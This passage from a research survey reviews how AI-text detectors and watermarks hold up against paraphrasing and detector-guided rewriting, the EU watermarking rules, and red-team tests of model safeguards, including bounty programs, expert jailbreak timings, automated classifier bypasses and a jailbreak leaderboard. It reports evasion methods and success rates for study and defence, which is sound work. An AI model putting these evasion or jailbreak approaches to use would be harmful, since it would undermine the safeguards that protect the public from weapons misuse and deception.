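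Detection also depends on who wrote the first draft. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, took 1,800 human texts and had four small open models write new texts on the same subjects, rewrite their own output, and rewrite the human originals. At a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars detected 93.5% of the direct AI texts and 83.0% of those the same model had rewritten, but only 15.1% of the human texts a model had rewritten. Fast-DetectGPT detected 91.2%, 78.3% and 30.8%, respectively.

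Whether 15.1% is a bad result depends on a university's rules. A university that lets students polish their own drafts with AI would want these essays to pass, but one that bans all use of AI would miss most violations of this kind.

### Detectors trained on rewritten text

Companies now sell "humanizers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Detector makers have responded by training on the humanizers' output. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) describe such a detector from their employer, Pangram. They put both human and AI texts through humanizers and kept the original labels, so that the detector would learn to ignore the rewriting. They used only the better humanizers, because including the poor ones led the detector to flag more human writing as AI.

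On student essays, at a false positive rate of 5%, GPTZero's detection rate fell from 99.7% on plain AI text to 60.0% on humanized text. Binoculars fell from 94.2% to 28.2%. DAMAGE caught all the plain AI text and 98.3% of the humanized text. The researchers also trained a new humanizer on examples that DAMAGE had missed, and DAMAGE still caught 93.2% of its output at the default threshold. This attack was mild because they trained the humanizer only once and did not let it check its drafts.

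Training on humanized text mattered less than the headline results suggest. Pangram's ordinary detector, which was not trained on humanized text, also caught 95.7% at the same false positive rate. The detectors differed much more at their default thresholds, where DAMAGE caught 97.5% of humanized texts and the ordinary detector caught 73.1%. But at those thresholds DAMAGE also wrongly flagged about 3.4% of human essays, compared with 0.27% for the ordinary detector.

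Pangram has since said that some of its internal models catch humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing as AI-generated. Selling these models would make detection harder to evade, but it would also lead to more false accusations.

Outside researchers have confirmed that the best commercial detectors are much better than the free ones. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open one on 1,992 human passages, including news, reviews, résumés and novels, and on matching passages from each of four models from late 2024 or 2025. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never flagged human text as AI or missed AI text. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Pangram's miss rate was at most 2% for every model. Pangram was the only detector that could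 keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

Jabarian and Imas also tested one humanizer, StealthGPT. Pangram's miss rate stayed low, while GPTZero and Originality were susceptible to it. This is good evidence that not every rewrite defeats every detector, though it covers only one tool as it was in 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested newer versions of the same three commercial detectors, released in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages by human writers, and Originality flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught nearly every text that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a plain prompt. When the models had five passages by an author to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. In scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29%.

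Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing, but it found that text can avoid detection without it. Its results also show that establishing a low false positive rate requires a large test. Finding no errors in 495 passages is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 false accusations in 10,000 essays. The passages were by established writers, so the test provides little evidence about false positives for students or people writing in a second language.

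### Rewriting guided by a detector

In most of these experiments, the detector played no part in the rewriting. An attacker with access to a detector can do better by using its score as a guide. Sadasivan and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Lu and colleagues that used a stand-in detector to choose which words and sentences to replace. Cheng and colleagues went further, using a detector to guide the paraphraser's choices throughout the rewriting.

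The experiment used six detectors and two watermark tests on 2,000 AI texts and 2,000 human texts, at a false positive rate of 1%. Ordinary paraphrasing reduced detection by an average of 30% from its starting level. When OpenAI's larger GPT-2 classifier guided the paraphrasing, the average reduction was 88%. The strongest of the six detectors, a classifier called MAGE, caught 76.8% of the AI texts when they were unaltered, 61.6% after ordinary paraphrasing and 14.2% after guided paraphrasing.

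The 88% should be read with care because five of the six detectors had caught less than a third of the unaltered texts. RADAR's detection rate, for example, fell from 12.4% to 4.4%, a large relative drop, but it had already missed most of them. The result for MAGE is more informative because the attacker used a different detector as the guide, so hiding MAGE's scores would not have prevented the attack. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all learn to recognize human writing in roughly the same way, so a text that passes one tends to pass the others. GPT-4o rated the quality of 87% of the guided paraphrases at 4 or 5 out of 5, but no people rated them.

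Later attacks may be even stronger. Shill and Nandi cite Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), who trained a rewriter by rewarding it for evading detectors and reduced the average detection rate to 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1%.

Commercial humanizers probably make some use of detectors too, and their effect on detection is easier to measure. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested 11 of them on 33 AI-generated texts in October 2026, using seven commercial detectors to score the results. The average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.13 for the least successful tool to 0.96 for the most successful, and nine of the tools scored at least 0.60. A tool could still get a high average if one detector caught nearly all of its texts and the other six failed.

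Wang and colleagues used a program to check whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived paraphrasing. Twenty of the texts contained such details, and each tool changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those texts. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, where rewording isn't always an error. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%. The tool that evaded detection best altered details in 65% of the texts, but across all the tools there was no clear relation between evasion and accuracy. Anyone who hands in humanized text without checking it risks a wrong date or a garbled name, which a teacher may notice even if the detector doesn't flag the text.

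The same study tested five detectors on 92 passages from US government agencies. AI models had rewritten the passages in heavy, formal prose, and an open humanizer had then rewritten them again. At a false positive rate of 5%, four of the detectors, including Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR, caught only 5% to 20% of the humanized versions. Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a list of possible answers, caught 57% when asked simply who had written the text. But at its natural threshold of 0.5, it also labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

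Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than guessing on the formal rewrites by 2026 models, with AUROCs below 0.4. The researchers had asked the models to rewrite human originals in this style, so the rewrites are a harder case than ordinary chatbot text. Still, the results show that a predictability test can fail badly on models and styles its developers did not have in mind.

### Does paraphrasing defeat detection?

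Those who expect paraphrasing to keep defeating detectors can rely on more than the 2023 results. A detector can use only the differences between human and AI text, and an attacker can keep removing them. Each improvement in language models gives the attacker a better paraphraser. An attacker can also use a detector to guide rewriting that evades it, and this works against other detectors as well. Retrieval doesn't depend on differences between human and AI text, but repeated paraphrasing weakens it, and people can write with a model that keeps no database. The defender can't lower the detection threshold without accusing more innocent people.

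The best commercial detectors have kept up with paraphrasing tools so far. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram detected almost all of the humanized text and rarely flagged human writing as AI-generated. A paraphraser is a language model, and it leaves traces that a classifier can learn. Most people who rewrite an essay use a ready-made tool once rather than searching for a version that passes several detectors. Anyone who does search harder has to accept more changes to the text and spend more time checking it.

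The theory gives some support to this second position. DAMAGE caught 98.3% of humanized essays at a false positive rate of 5%. By the bound on detection rates, this is possible only if the total variation distance between the human and AI texts in Masrour and colleagues' collection was at least about 0.93, so those humanizers were far from making AI essays indistinguishable from human ones. A detector's failure proves much less, because a better detector might have found differences it missed, so none of the attacks so far shows that the differences are gone.

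The evidence suggests that casual rewriting no longer reliably evades the best detectors, while guided rewriting easily evades the open ones. These results leave an important gap, because Cheng and colleagues did not test Pangram or its competitors, and Jabarian and Imas did not test an attacker who could see a detector's scores.

A test that closed this gap would give an attacker 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries at each text with access to one commercial detector, then score the results with another that the attacker had never seen. People would check that each version was still accurate and well written. The researchers would set the detection threshold beforehand on separate human writing, including essays by students and second-language writers. They would need thousands of these essays, because even zero false positives in 3,000 would show only that the false positive rate is probably below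 0.1%. If the detection rate for the texts that passed the human check fell towards the false positive rate as the number of tries grew, paraphrasing would be an effective way to evade detection in practice. If it levelled off well above that rate, the detector would be responding to something that rewording doesn't remove.

Researchers could examine the claim that AI text is becoming undetectable in principle by repeating the test with each new generation of models. They could run an unchanged detector on the new text, then retrain it and run it again. A detector that regains its accuracy after retraining was only out of date. If retraining restored less accuracy each time, even with plenty of new examples, that would suggest the differences between human and AI text were disappearing.

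## Laboratory experiments: paraphrasing text to remove a watermark

A watermark can work even if AI text reads exactly like human text, but it is a pattern of word choices, so paraphrasing weakens it by replacing words. How much of the pattern survives depends mainly on the length of the text and how thoroughly someone rewrites it.

### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) proposed the design that most later experiments attack or try to improve. Before a model picks its next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The watermarking software combines the previous token with a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities.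 The split changes with the previous token, so no word is green throughout a text.

The bonus has the most effect where many words would fit. After "Barack", the score for "Obama" is so high that the model will almost certainly choose it even if it is red. This keeps the text accurate, but it leaves hardly any watermark in predictable text, such as a memorized passage.

Anyone with the key can test a text by recreating the lists and counting the green tokens, without running the model. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens at a rate of about γ, the share of the vocabulary that is green. The test computes

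z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text in tokens. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the standard deviation of that number. A threshold of z = 4 should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens with a small model, OPT-1.3B, and the test caught 98.4% of them at this threshold. Most of the misses were predictable texts.

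### What rewriting does to the count

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, has 140 green tokens. About 100 would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 5.7 and the test flags the text. Someone then paraphrases it, which leaves 112 green tokens, and z falls to 1.7. A text of 1,200 tokens with the same green share of 56% would have 672 green tokens, 72 more than expected by chance, and z would be 4.2.

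| Text | Green tokens | z | Chance that z exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unaltered | 140 (70%) | 5.7 | 96% |
| 200 tokens, paraphrased | 112 (56%) | 1.7 | 1% |
| 1,200 tokens, paraphrased | 672 (56%) | 4.2 | 56% |

The last column accounts for variation between texts, on the assumption that the green share is an average and that each token is green or red independently of the others.

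At a fixed green share, z grows with the square root of the length. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, turned this into a formula for the length a test needs. If paraphrased text has γT(1 + ε) green tokens, z should reach the threshold at about

T = z²(1 − γ)/(ε²γ)

In the example, 56% is 12% more than 50%, so ε is 0.12 and the test needs about 1,100 tokens. A more thorough paraphrase that halved ε would quadruple the number of tokens needed, to about 4,400.

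Partial rewriting often leaves enough of the watermark to detect. A token's color depends on the token before it, so the watermark survives wherever two neighboring tokens stay the same. The texts from OPT-1.3B were about 80% green on average. At that rate, an attacker replacing tokens at random would have to change about 31% of a 200-token text, or about 54% of a 1,000-token text, to lower its expected z-score to 4.

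Making the split depend on several preceding tokens instead of one makes the lists harder for outsiders to work out, but it can also make the watermark easier to remove by rewording, because each replacement disturbs the color of more tokens. If the split depends on all of the previous four tokens, a run of five has to survive intact to guarantee the color of the last one, and changing about 14% of the 200-token text would be enough to remove the watermark.

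### Traces in paraphrased text

The reliability study tested these predictions on text from a watermarked version of Llama 7B, using GPT-3.5 and DIPPER as paraphrasers. The watermark test had an AUROC above 0.999 on unaltered text. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens, and by less than 0.1 for texts that were originally 600 tokens long. GPT-3.5 also shortened the 600-token texts to about 300 tokens, which left less text to test.

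As with Binoculars, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a strict threshold. Paraphrased 200-token texts like the one in the example above would give an AUROC of about 0.88, but a threshold of 4 would catch only 1% of them. So the AUROCs show that traces of the watermark survive paraphrasing, but a test strict enough to support an accusation could still miss them in a short text.

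Kirchenbauer and colleagues also recruited 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers by hand, with $100 gift certificates for the best. The students, who did not know how the watermark worked, had to remove it while keeping the meaning and length. They weakened it more than either paraphraser did, but on average the test could still detect their text after about 800 tokens (roughly 600 words), at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. This is encouraging for a teacher checking a long essay, but much less so for a website checking short product reviews.

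People also paste AI passages into their own writing. Suppose a 600-token document is human-written except for 150 tokens of watermarked text, 80% of them green. The whole document has a z of about 3.7, just below the threshold, while the pasted passage alone has a z of 7.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore built a test that searches a document for the stretch with the highest z. Searching many stretches makes a false match more likely, so the threshold has to rise. On documents with pasted passages, this test outperformed both RADAR and the retrieval method of Krishna and colleagues, although retrieval matched or beat the watermark on paraphrased text.

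### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text, also uses a secret key and the preceding tokens, but it chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead of raising scores. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, a random function based on the key and the previous four tokens gives every candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number wins, the software breaks ties at random, and the last candidate left becomes the next token. Three rounds need eight candidates, and most of the published experiments used 30 rounds.

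To test a text, someone with the key recomputes the scores of its tokens in every round and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and watermarked text scores higher because winning tokens tend to have more 1s.

The tournament preserves text quality better than the green list. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the tournament has one round and two draws. If only the first word scores 1, it has a 99% chance of winning, because it loses only when both draws produce the second word. If only the second word scores 1, the first has an 81% chance, because it wins only when both draws produce it. These chances average 90%, the original probability. With a green list and the bonus of 2 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, the first word's average chance would fall to about 83%.

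In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the rate of positive user ratings differed by 0.01% between watermarked and unwatermarked text, and the rate of negative ratings by 0.02%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. On a smaller model, the tournament slowed text generation by 0.57%. Google then applied the watermark to Gemini's responses.

Better quality doesn't make the watermark harder to remove, and Dathathri and colleagues list paraphrasing among its weaknesses, though they add that paraphrasing usually changes the text significantly. They also note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves fewer for the tournament to choose from. If that holds for 2026 models, their watermarks may be weaker than those in the early experiments even before paraphrasing.

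Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that light editing probably won't remove it completely, but replacing every word will. The company's documentation, which the United Nations University quotes, warns that the mark may not survive heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing.

Anthropic adds that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrote it, but if another model did, the text is still just as AI-made. The second model may also add its own watermark. A translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word, and the same should be true of a paraphrase. Someone who wants unmarked text therefore needs a paraphraser without a watermark. Many people can run one on their own computers, and Dathathri and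 colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have been less favorable to watermarks than the reliability study. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that neural paraphrasers succeeded against every watermark it tested. The most effective paraphraser used Pegasus, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards, so the attack doesn't require a frontier model or much computing.

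*Vaporizer* also describes a trade-off in which more effective attacks do more damage to the text. Its measurements for one watermark suggest that the damage depends on the tool. A simple paraphraser multiplied the text's error score by about five. Pegasus cut the error score by 94% and made the text easier to read, but also 18% less complex. Spammers might prefer the simpler prose, though a student might lose marks for it.

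*Vaporizer* suggests that a detector could flag texts with both a borderline watermark score and signs of poor quality. This would probably catch some crude paraphrases, but it would also cast suspicion on people who write badly or in a second language, which a watermark's low false positive rate is supposed to prevent.

Adaptive attacks, which adjust the rewriting to weaken the watermark, do better than ordinary paraphrasing. *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2025) compared one such attack with DIPPER and others on seven watermarks, including the original green list. The new attack had the highest success rate, which is the share of watermarked texts that the detection test classified as unmarked after the attack. A language model judged that it preserved meaning better than DIPPER, even though it changed the wording more. Harel-Canada's volunteers were harder to satisfy than automated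 judges, so a human check of this attack would be valuable.

*MarkSec* (2026) tested attacks on six families of watermark and counted a success only if the attack removed the watermark and the text passed an automatic quality check. The ranking of attacks changed with the definition of success and with the quality check, and removal rates alone could overstate an attack's practical strength. For example, suppose one attack removes the watermark from 90 texts in 100 but leaves only 30 of them usable, while another removes it from 60 and leaves 50 usable. The second attack gives the attacker more usable texts despite its lower removal rate.

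This supports some caution about high removal rates, but watermarks remain vulnerable to a determined attacker, who can discard the damaged versions and keep trying. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that even the strong watermarks of the time were less secure than people wanted, especially against sophisticated attacks.

### Watermarks designed to survive rewriting

If paraphrasing changes words but keeps meaning, a designer can try to base the watermark on meaning. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) is an early attempt. It derives the word preferences from the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens, so replacing a word with a synonym should leave the preferences for the next word much the same. This was one of the seven watermarks in the bias-inversion tests, and the adaptive attack beat the competing attacks on it too.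 Its weakness is that it still marks individual words, so a paraphraser may choose words other than the favored ones even when the preferences stay the same.

Ye, Dey and colleagues (2026) avoid this by marking whole sentences. Their system, SWAN, uses Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation for who does what to whom in a sentence, regardless of phrasing. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The plan was rejected by the committee" have the same representation. SWAN prompts a model to write sentences whose representations carry the watermark's signature. The researchers argue that any paraphrase that preserves the meaning therefore preserves the signature.

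The argument is sound if the software recovers the same representation from both versions, which is harder with long or ambiguous sentences. It also covers only attackers who keep each sentence's meaning. A student can merge sentences, drop an example or make a different point and still have a good essay, and the impossibility proof in *Watermarks in the Sand* allows for such changes. A watermark in the meaning would at least make automatic rewording less useful and force an attacker to change what the text says.

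Other designers use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a damaged message remains readable. In the simplest code, a sender repeats each bit five times, so the codeword 11111 stands for 1 and 00000 for 0. If two of the five copies change, the receiver can still recover the bit by choosing the nearer codeword. *Look It Up* (2026) applies this idea to a watermark that carries a message of several bits. Its test compares the text with a codebook and picks the codeword that needs the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions to match.

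The experiments in *Look It Up* allowed an attacker to edit 10% of the tokens. Inserting words did more damage than other edits and more often led the test to recover the wrong message. These experiments cover light polishing, but a thorough paraphrase changes far more than 10% of the tokens. Francati and colleagues also found a much higher theoretical limit for watermarks made of bits, at half of the bits.

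*Look It Up* leaves out complete rewrites on the grounds that they are close to writing a new text, and anyone who can do a complete rewrite could generate an unmarked text directly. This is true of an attacker who has an equally good model without a watermark. It is less convincing for an attacker with a weak paraphraser, who can take the ideas and structure from a strong model's text and needs the paraphraser only to reword it. The attack in *Watermarks in the Sand* worked this way.

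### Watermarks when nobody tries to remove them

Most people who use AI text have no reason to disguise it, so they post it unchanged or lightly edited. A watermark then identifies long passages with very few false alarms. A website that checked 100 million human-written posts with a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 3,000, compared with a million at a rate of 1%. To keep the rate that low, the test has to count each repeated phrase only once. Otherwise, human-written text that often repeats a phrase that happens to be green could exceed the threshold. Dathathri and colleagues also found that SynthID-Text works consistently across languages, whereas a trained detector does poorly in languages missing from its training data.

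This makes watermarks useful for estimating how much of a website's text came from a particular model, or for keeping a model's output out of the next model's training data. Neither task requires the test to catch every text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that watermarking makes otherwise unnoticed AI text detectable by default, unless someone makes an effort to hide it. They are less enthusiastic about using watermarks in classrooms, where a false accusation is serious and catching a student does little for education.

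According to Anthropic, a watermark match shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If someone writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the English text will be fully watermarked even though every idea in it is theirs. *MarkSec* also covers spoofing, in which an attacker creates a false match by producing text that resembles a provider's watermarked output, making the provider appear responsible for it.

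### Marking rules in the European Union

Text watermarks have become much more common because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

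The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies can meet this duty. Signing is voluntary. According to Anthropic, about 190 organizations had signed by August. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Images, audio and video normally need two kinds of marking, but plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry a separate label in its file data. Providers may also keep records of their output to supplement the watermark, which would permit the kind of search that Krishna and colleagues proposed.

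Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports that the drafters discussed the 200-token limit with major providers. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The limit has more to do with text quality than with whether a watermark survives paraphrasing. In the worked example, a 200-token text was just long enough for the law to cover it, and one paraphrase reduced the chance of detecting the watermark from 96% to 1%.

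The code requires signatories to ensure that their marks withstand typical processing, including word substitution, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. For deliberate removal, they have to assess how well the marks resist threats that are plausible for the type of content. Both duties apply only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. Without that qualification, the rule on paraphrasing would require more than any text watermark has achieved in the experiments. The qualification allows a provider whose watermark fails after a thorough paraphrase to argue that no other provider's watermark does better.

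The code's rules on access to the watermark test may matter more for repeated attempts. Providers normally have to offer a free public test, but for free-form text they may restrict it to verified experts, including journalists, researchers and educational institutions, until more reliable methods exist. The code's stated reason is that weak results could mislead the public, but a restriction also prevents attackers from checking their drafts. In the 1,200-token example, each paraphrase has a 44% chance of escaping detection. Someone who could test five independent paraphrases would have a 94% chance of finding one that escapes, compared with 44% for someone who had to submit one untested. Paraphrases of the same text are not fully independent, so the real advantage would be smaller. The code also encourages providers to limit how often each user can query a test.

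Signatories must make their tests work together by February 2, 2027, for example through a shared service or a public signal that shows which provider's test to use. If someone paraphrased text with another company's watermarked model, a teacher could then find the second watermark without knowing which model to suspect. This would not help with paraphrases from a model that doesn't watermark its text.

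The code sets no minimum detection rate for either unaltered or paraphrased text. Until the EU's AI Office endorses common benchmarks, providers test their watermarks against internal benchmarks and industry practice, and regulators can review the results. Two companies can therefore both report a robust watermark even if one tested against a much weaker paraphraser than the other.

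## Tests of deployed models by people and by automated search

Companies choose their own tests for jailbreak safeguards, so attacks by outsiders on the finished product are useful evidence. Most of the laboratory attacks that sought answers to refused requests faced only the model's refusal training. Many commercial models now have separate classifiers as well, and an attacker has to get past every layer in the same attempt.

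### Training classifiers from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper Anthropic's researchers published in January 2025, describes a way to train such classifiers. The method starts with a constitution, a list of written rules about what the model may and may not provide. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

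A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, together with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates these examples, paraphrases them or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The input and output classifiers are trained on all these examples and on harmless requests written by contractors. When a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate examples for it instead of waiting for real attacks. Adding more kinds of rewriting to the training data generally made the classifiers more accurate, which is expected if the difficulty lies in the number of possible wordings.

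After every token, the output classifier produces a new score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer there. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but the classifier has to score unfinished text.

To test the system, the researchers built 10,000 jailbreak prompts around ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined published techniques, attacks from their own earlier tests, and rewritings such as translations, and kept only the prompts that worked on a model without refusal training. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and to 4.4% with them.

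That is a large improvement, but 440 of the 10,000 prompts (4.4%) still succeeded. Someone who sent 100 of them at random would expect about four to work. Those four might all concern the easier questions, since no single way of altering the text worked on all ten. The bar for success was also fairly low. An answer counted if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers, including at least two harmful ones.

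The sample of 5,000 real conversations had 19 more refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. The increase of almost a quarter in computing was more certain. The researchers also tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, without special training. The prompted model let more jailbreaks through, refused more real conversations and needed more computing.

These figures are for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic. Wrong refusals also rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations, so the increase affected students and chemists more than other users. The classifiers that Anthropic redesigned in 2026 flag far fewer conversations.

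### Paying people to break a prototype

Anthropic had earlier offered outsiders up to $15,000 each for a universal jailbreak of a stricter prototype. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom participated actively, and gave them ten questions about weapons. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

None of the 113 jailbreaks participants submitted got answers to all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no submission covered more than five questions, and no participant covered more than six by combining submissions. The result showed that classifiers could resist skilled people for a long time, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too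 much for any company to sell it.

Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The researchers illustrate this with an attacker who gets a detailed answer to 60% of the steps, the best result in the program. If a process has ten independent steps, the chance of a detailed answer to every one is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But an attacker can retry failed steps, and a partial answer may be enough for some of them, so the real protection is weaker than this.

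Many of the partial successes took advantage of the grading. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out a very long answer that happened to mention enough of the expected topics. The researchers later replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Even a model with no safeguards gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16% of them, because participants had changed the meaning of the original question in so many of them. Refusal training contributed little against people who were trying hard to get around it, lowering the rate only to 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

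An apparent universal jailbreak in one submission resulted from a mistake in the software around the classifiers. The system could still send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. An automated test of the classifier alone would have missed this mistake.

### The public contest

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, an average of roughly 900 chats and 11 hours each.

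Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline jailbreak, which worked on the last question only after the participant put parts of the answer into the prompt. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

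If the contest had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported no successes. A count of successes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the rate was changing. The four successes in the next two days suggest that a longer contest would have produced more.

Real attackers would have had a harder time for two reasons. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and took no action against people who triggered them hundreds of times. The grader made few mistakes. It returned a refusal instead of a score for about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of the results.

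A contest can also make a system look safer than it is, because it may not attract people who would rather keep a working jailbreak than hand it over for a prize. The eight questions covered only one kind of weapon, so the result doesn't measure how the model would handle requests about pathogens or computer attacks.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023, and its testers attack safeguards in cooperation with the leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

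The time needed to jailbreak a system has risen in some cases. On one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak that worked on requests about biological misuse. On another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer.

Xander Davies, who works on the testing team, called time a "pretty rough metric" in a talk on the results. The 10 minutes exclude the work of inventing the public jailbreak, which makes the 40-fold increase look larger than it was. But the testers were also gaining experience and building better tools, which makes the increase look smaller. Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks* that attackers have come up with more sophisticated methods every time defenders made progress.

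Protection also varied by type of request. On one model, a universal jailbreak took about five hours to find for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This helps explain why a company's safety report can describe a model as hard to break while people post harmful answers from it online. Davies reported that finding a jailbreak took about 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and about five hours for another's. Models that anyone can download were much easier to break, because an attacker can remove the refusal training cheaply and switch off any classifiers.

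The Institute compared models' scores on a set of hard science questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public contest it had run with the security company Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies described a slight upward trend in resistance as capability increased, far smaller than the differences that came from companies investing in classifiers and extra training. In some cases a more capable model may even be easier to attack. If it can interpret a language or code that its classifier can't, an attacker can get past the classifier by writing requests in that language or code.

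This seems to conflict with *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, in which attacks failed more often once the target was more capable than the attacker. But the attackers in that study were models, while people wrote the attacks in the Institute's data. A model that resists attacks from a weaker model may still be vulnerable to attacks that people write.

The experts' search ends with the first universal jailbreak, so it doesn't show how many others there are. The Institute also did not name the two systems in its main comparison, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

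In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated search, after months of development, got past Anthropic's classifiers at a cost of about $330 and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 at a cost of about $210. But the attacks needed 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively. The classifiers flagged many of these queries, and the accounts used were exempt from bans.

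### A leaderboard of safeguards

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* tests competing models the same way, relying mostly on a high volume of attempts rather than an expert's time. It covers tests from June and July 2026 on four flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the prompts because companies tend to patch the exact wording that circulates widely. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 from the techniques that usually work best.

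The researchers tested the combinations on requests from a set of 360, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specific technical details, and half were broader but openly harmful. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least four went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of these went on to all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a domain if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%). The table counts each universal jailbreak once, even if it worked in several domains.

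| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
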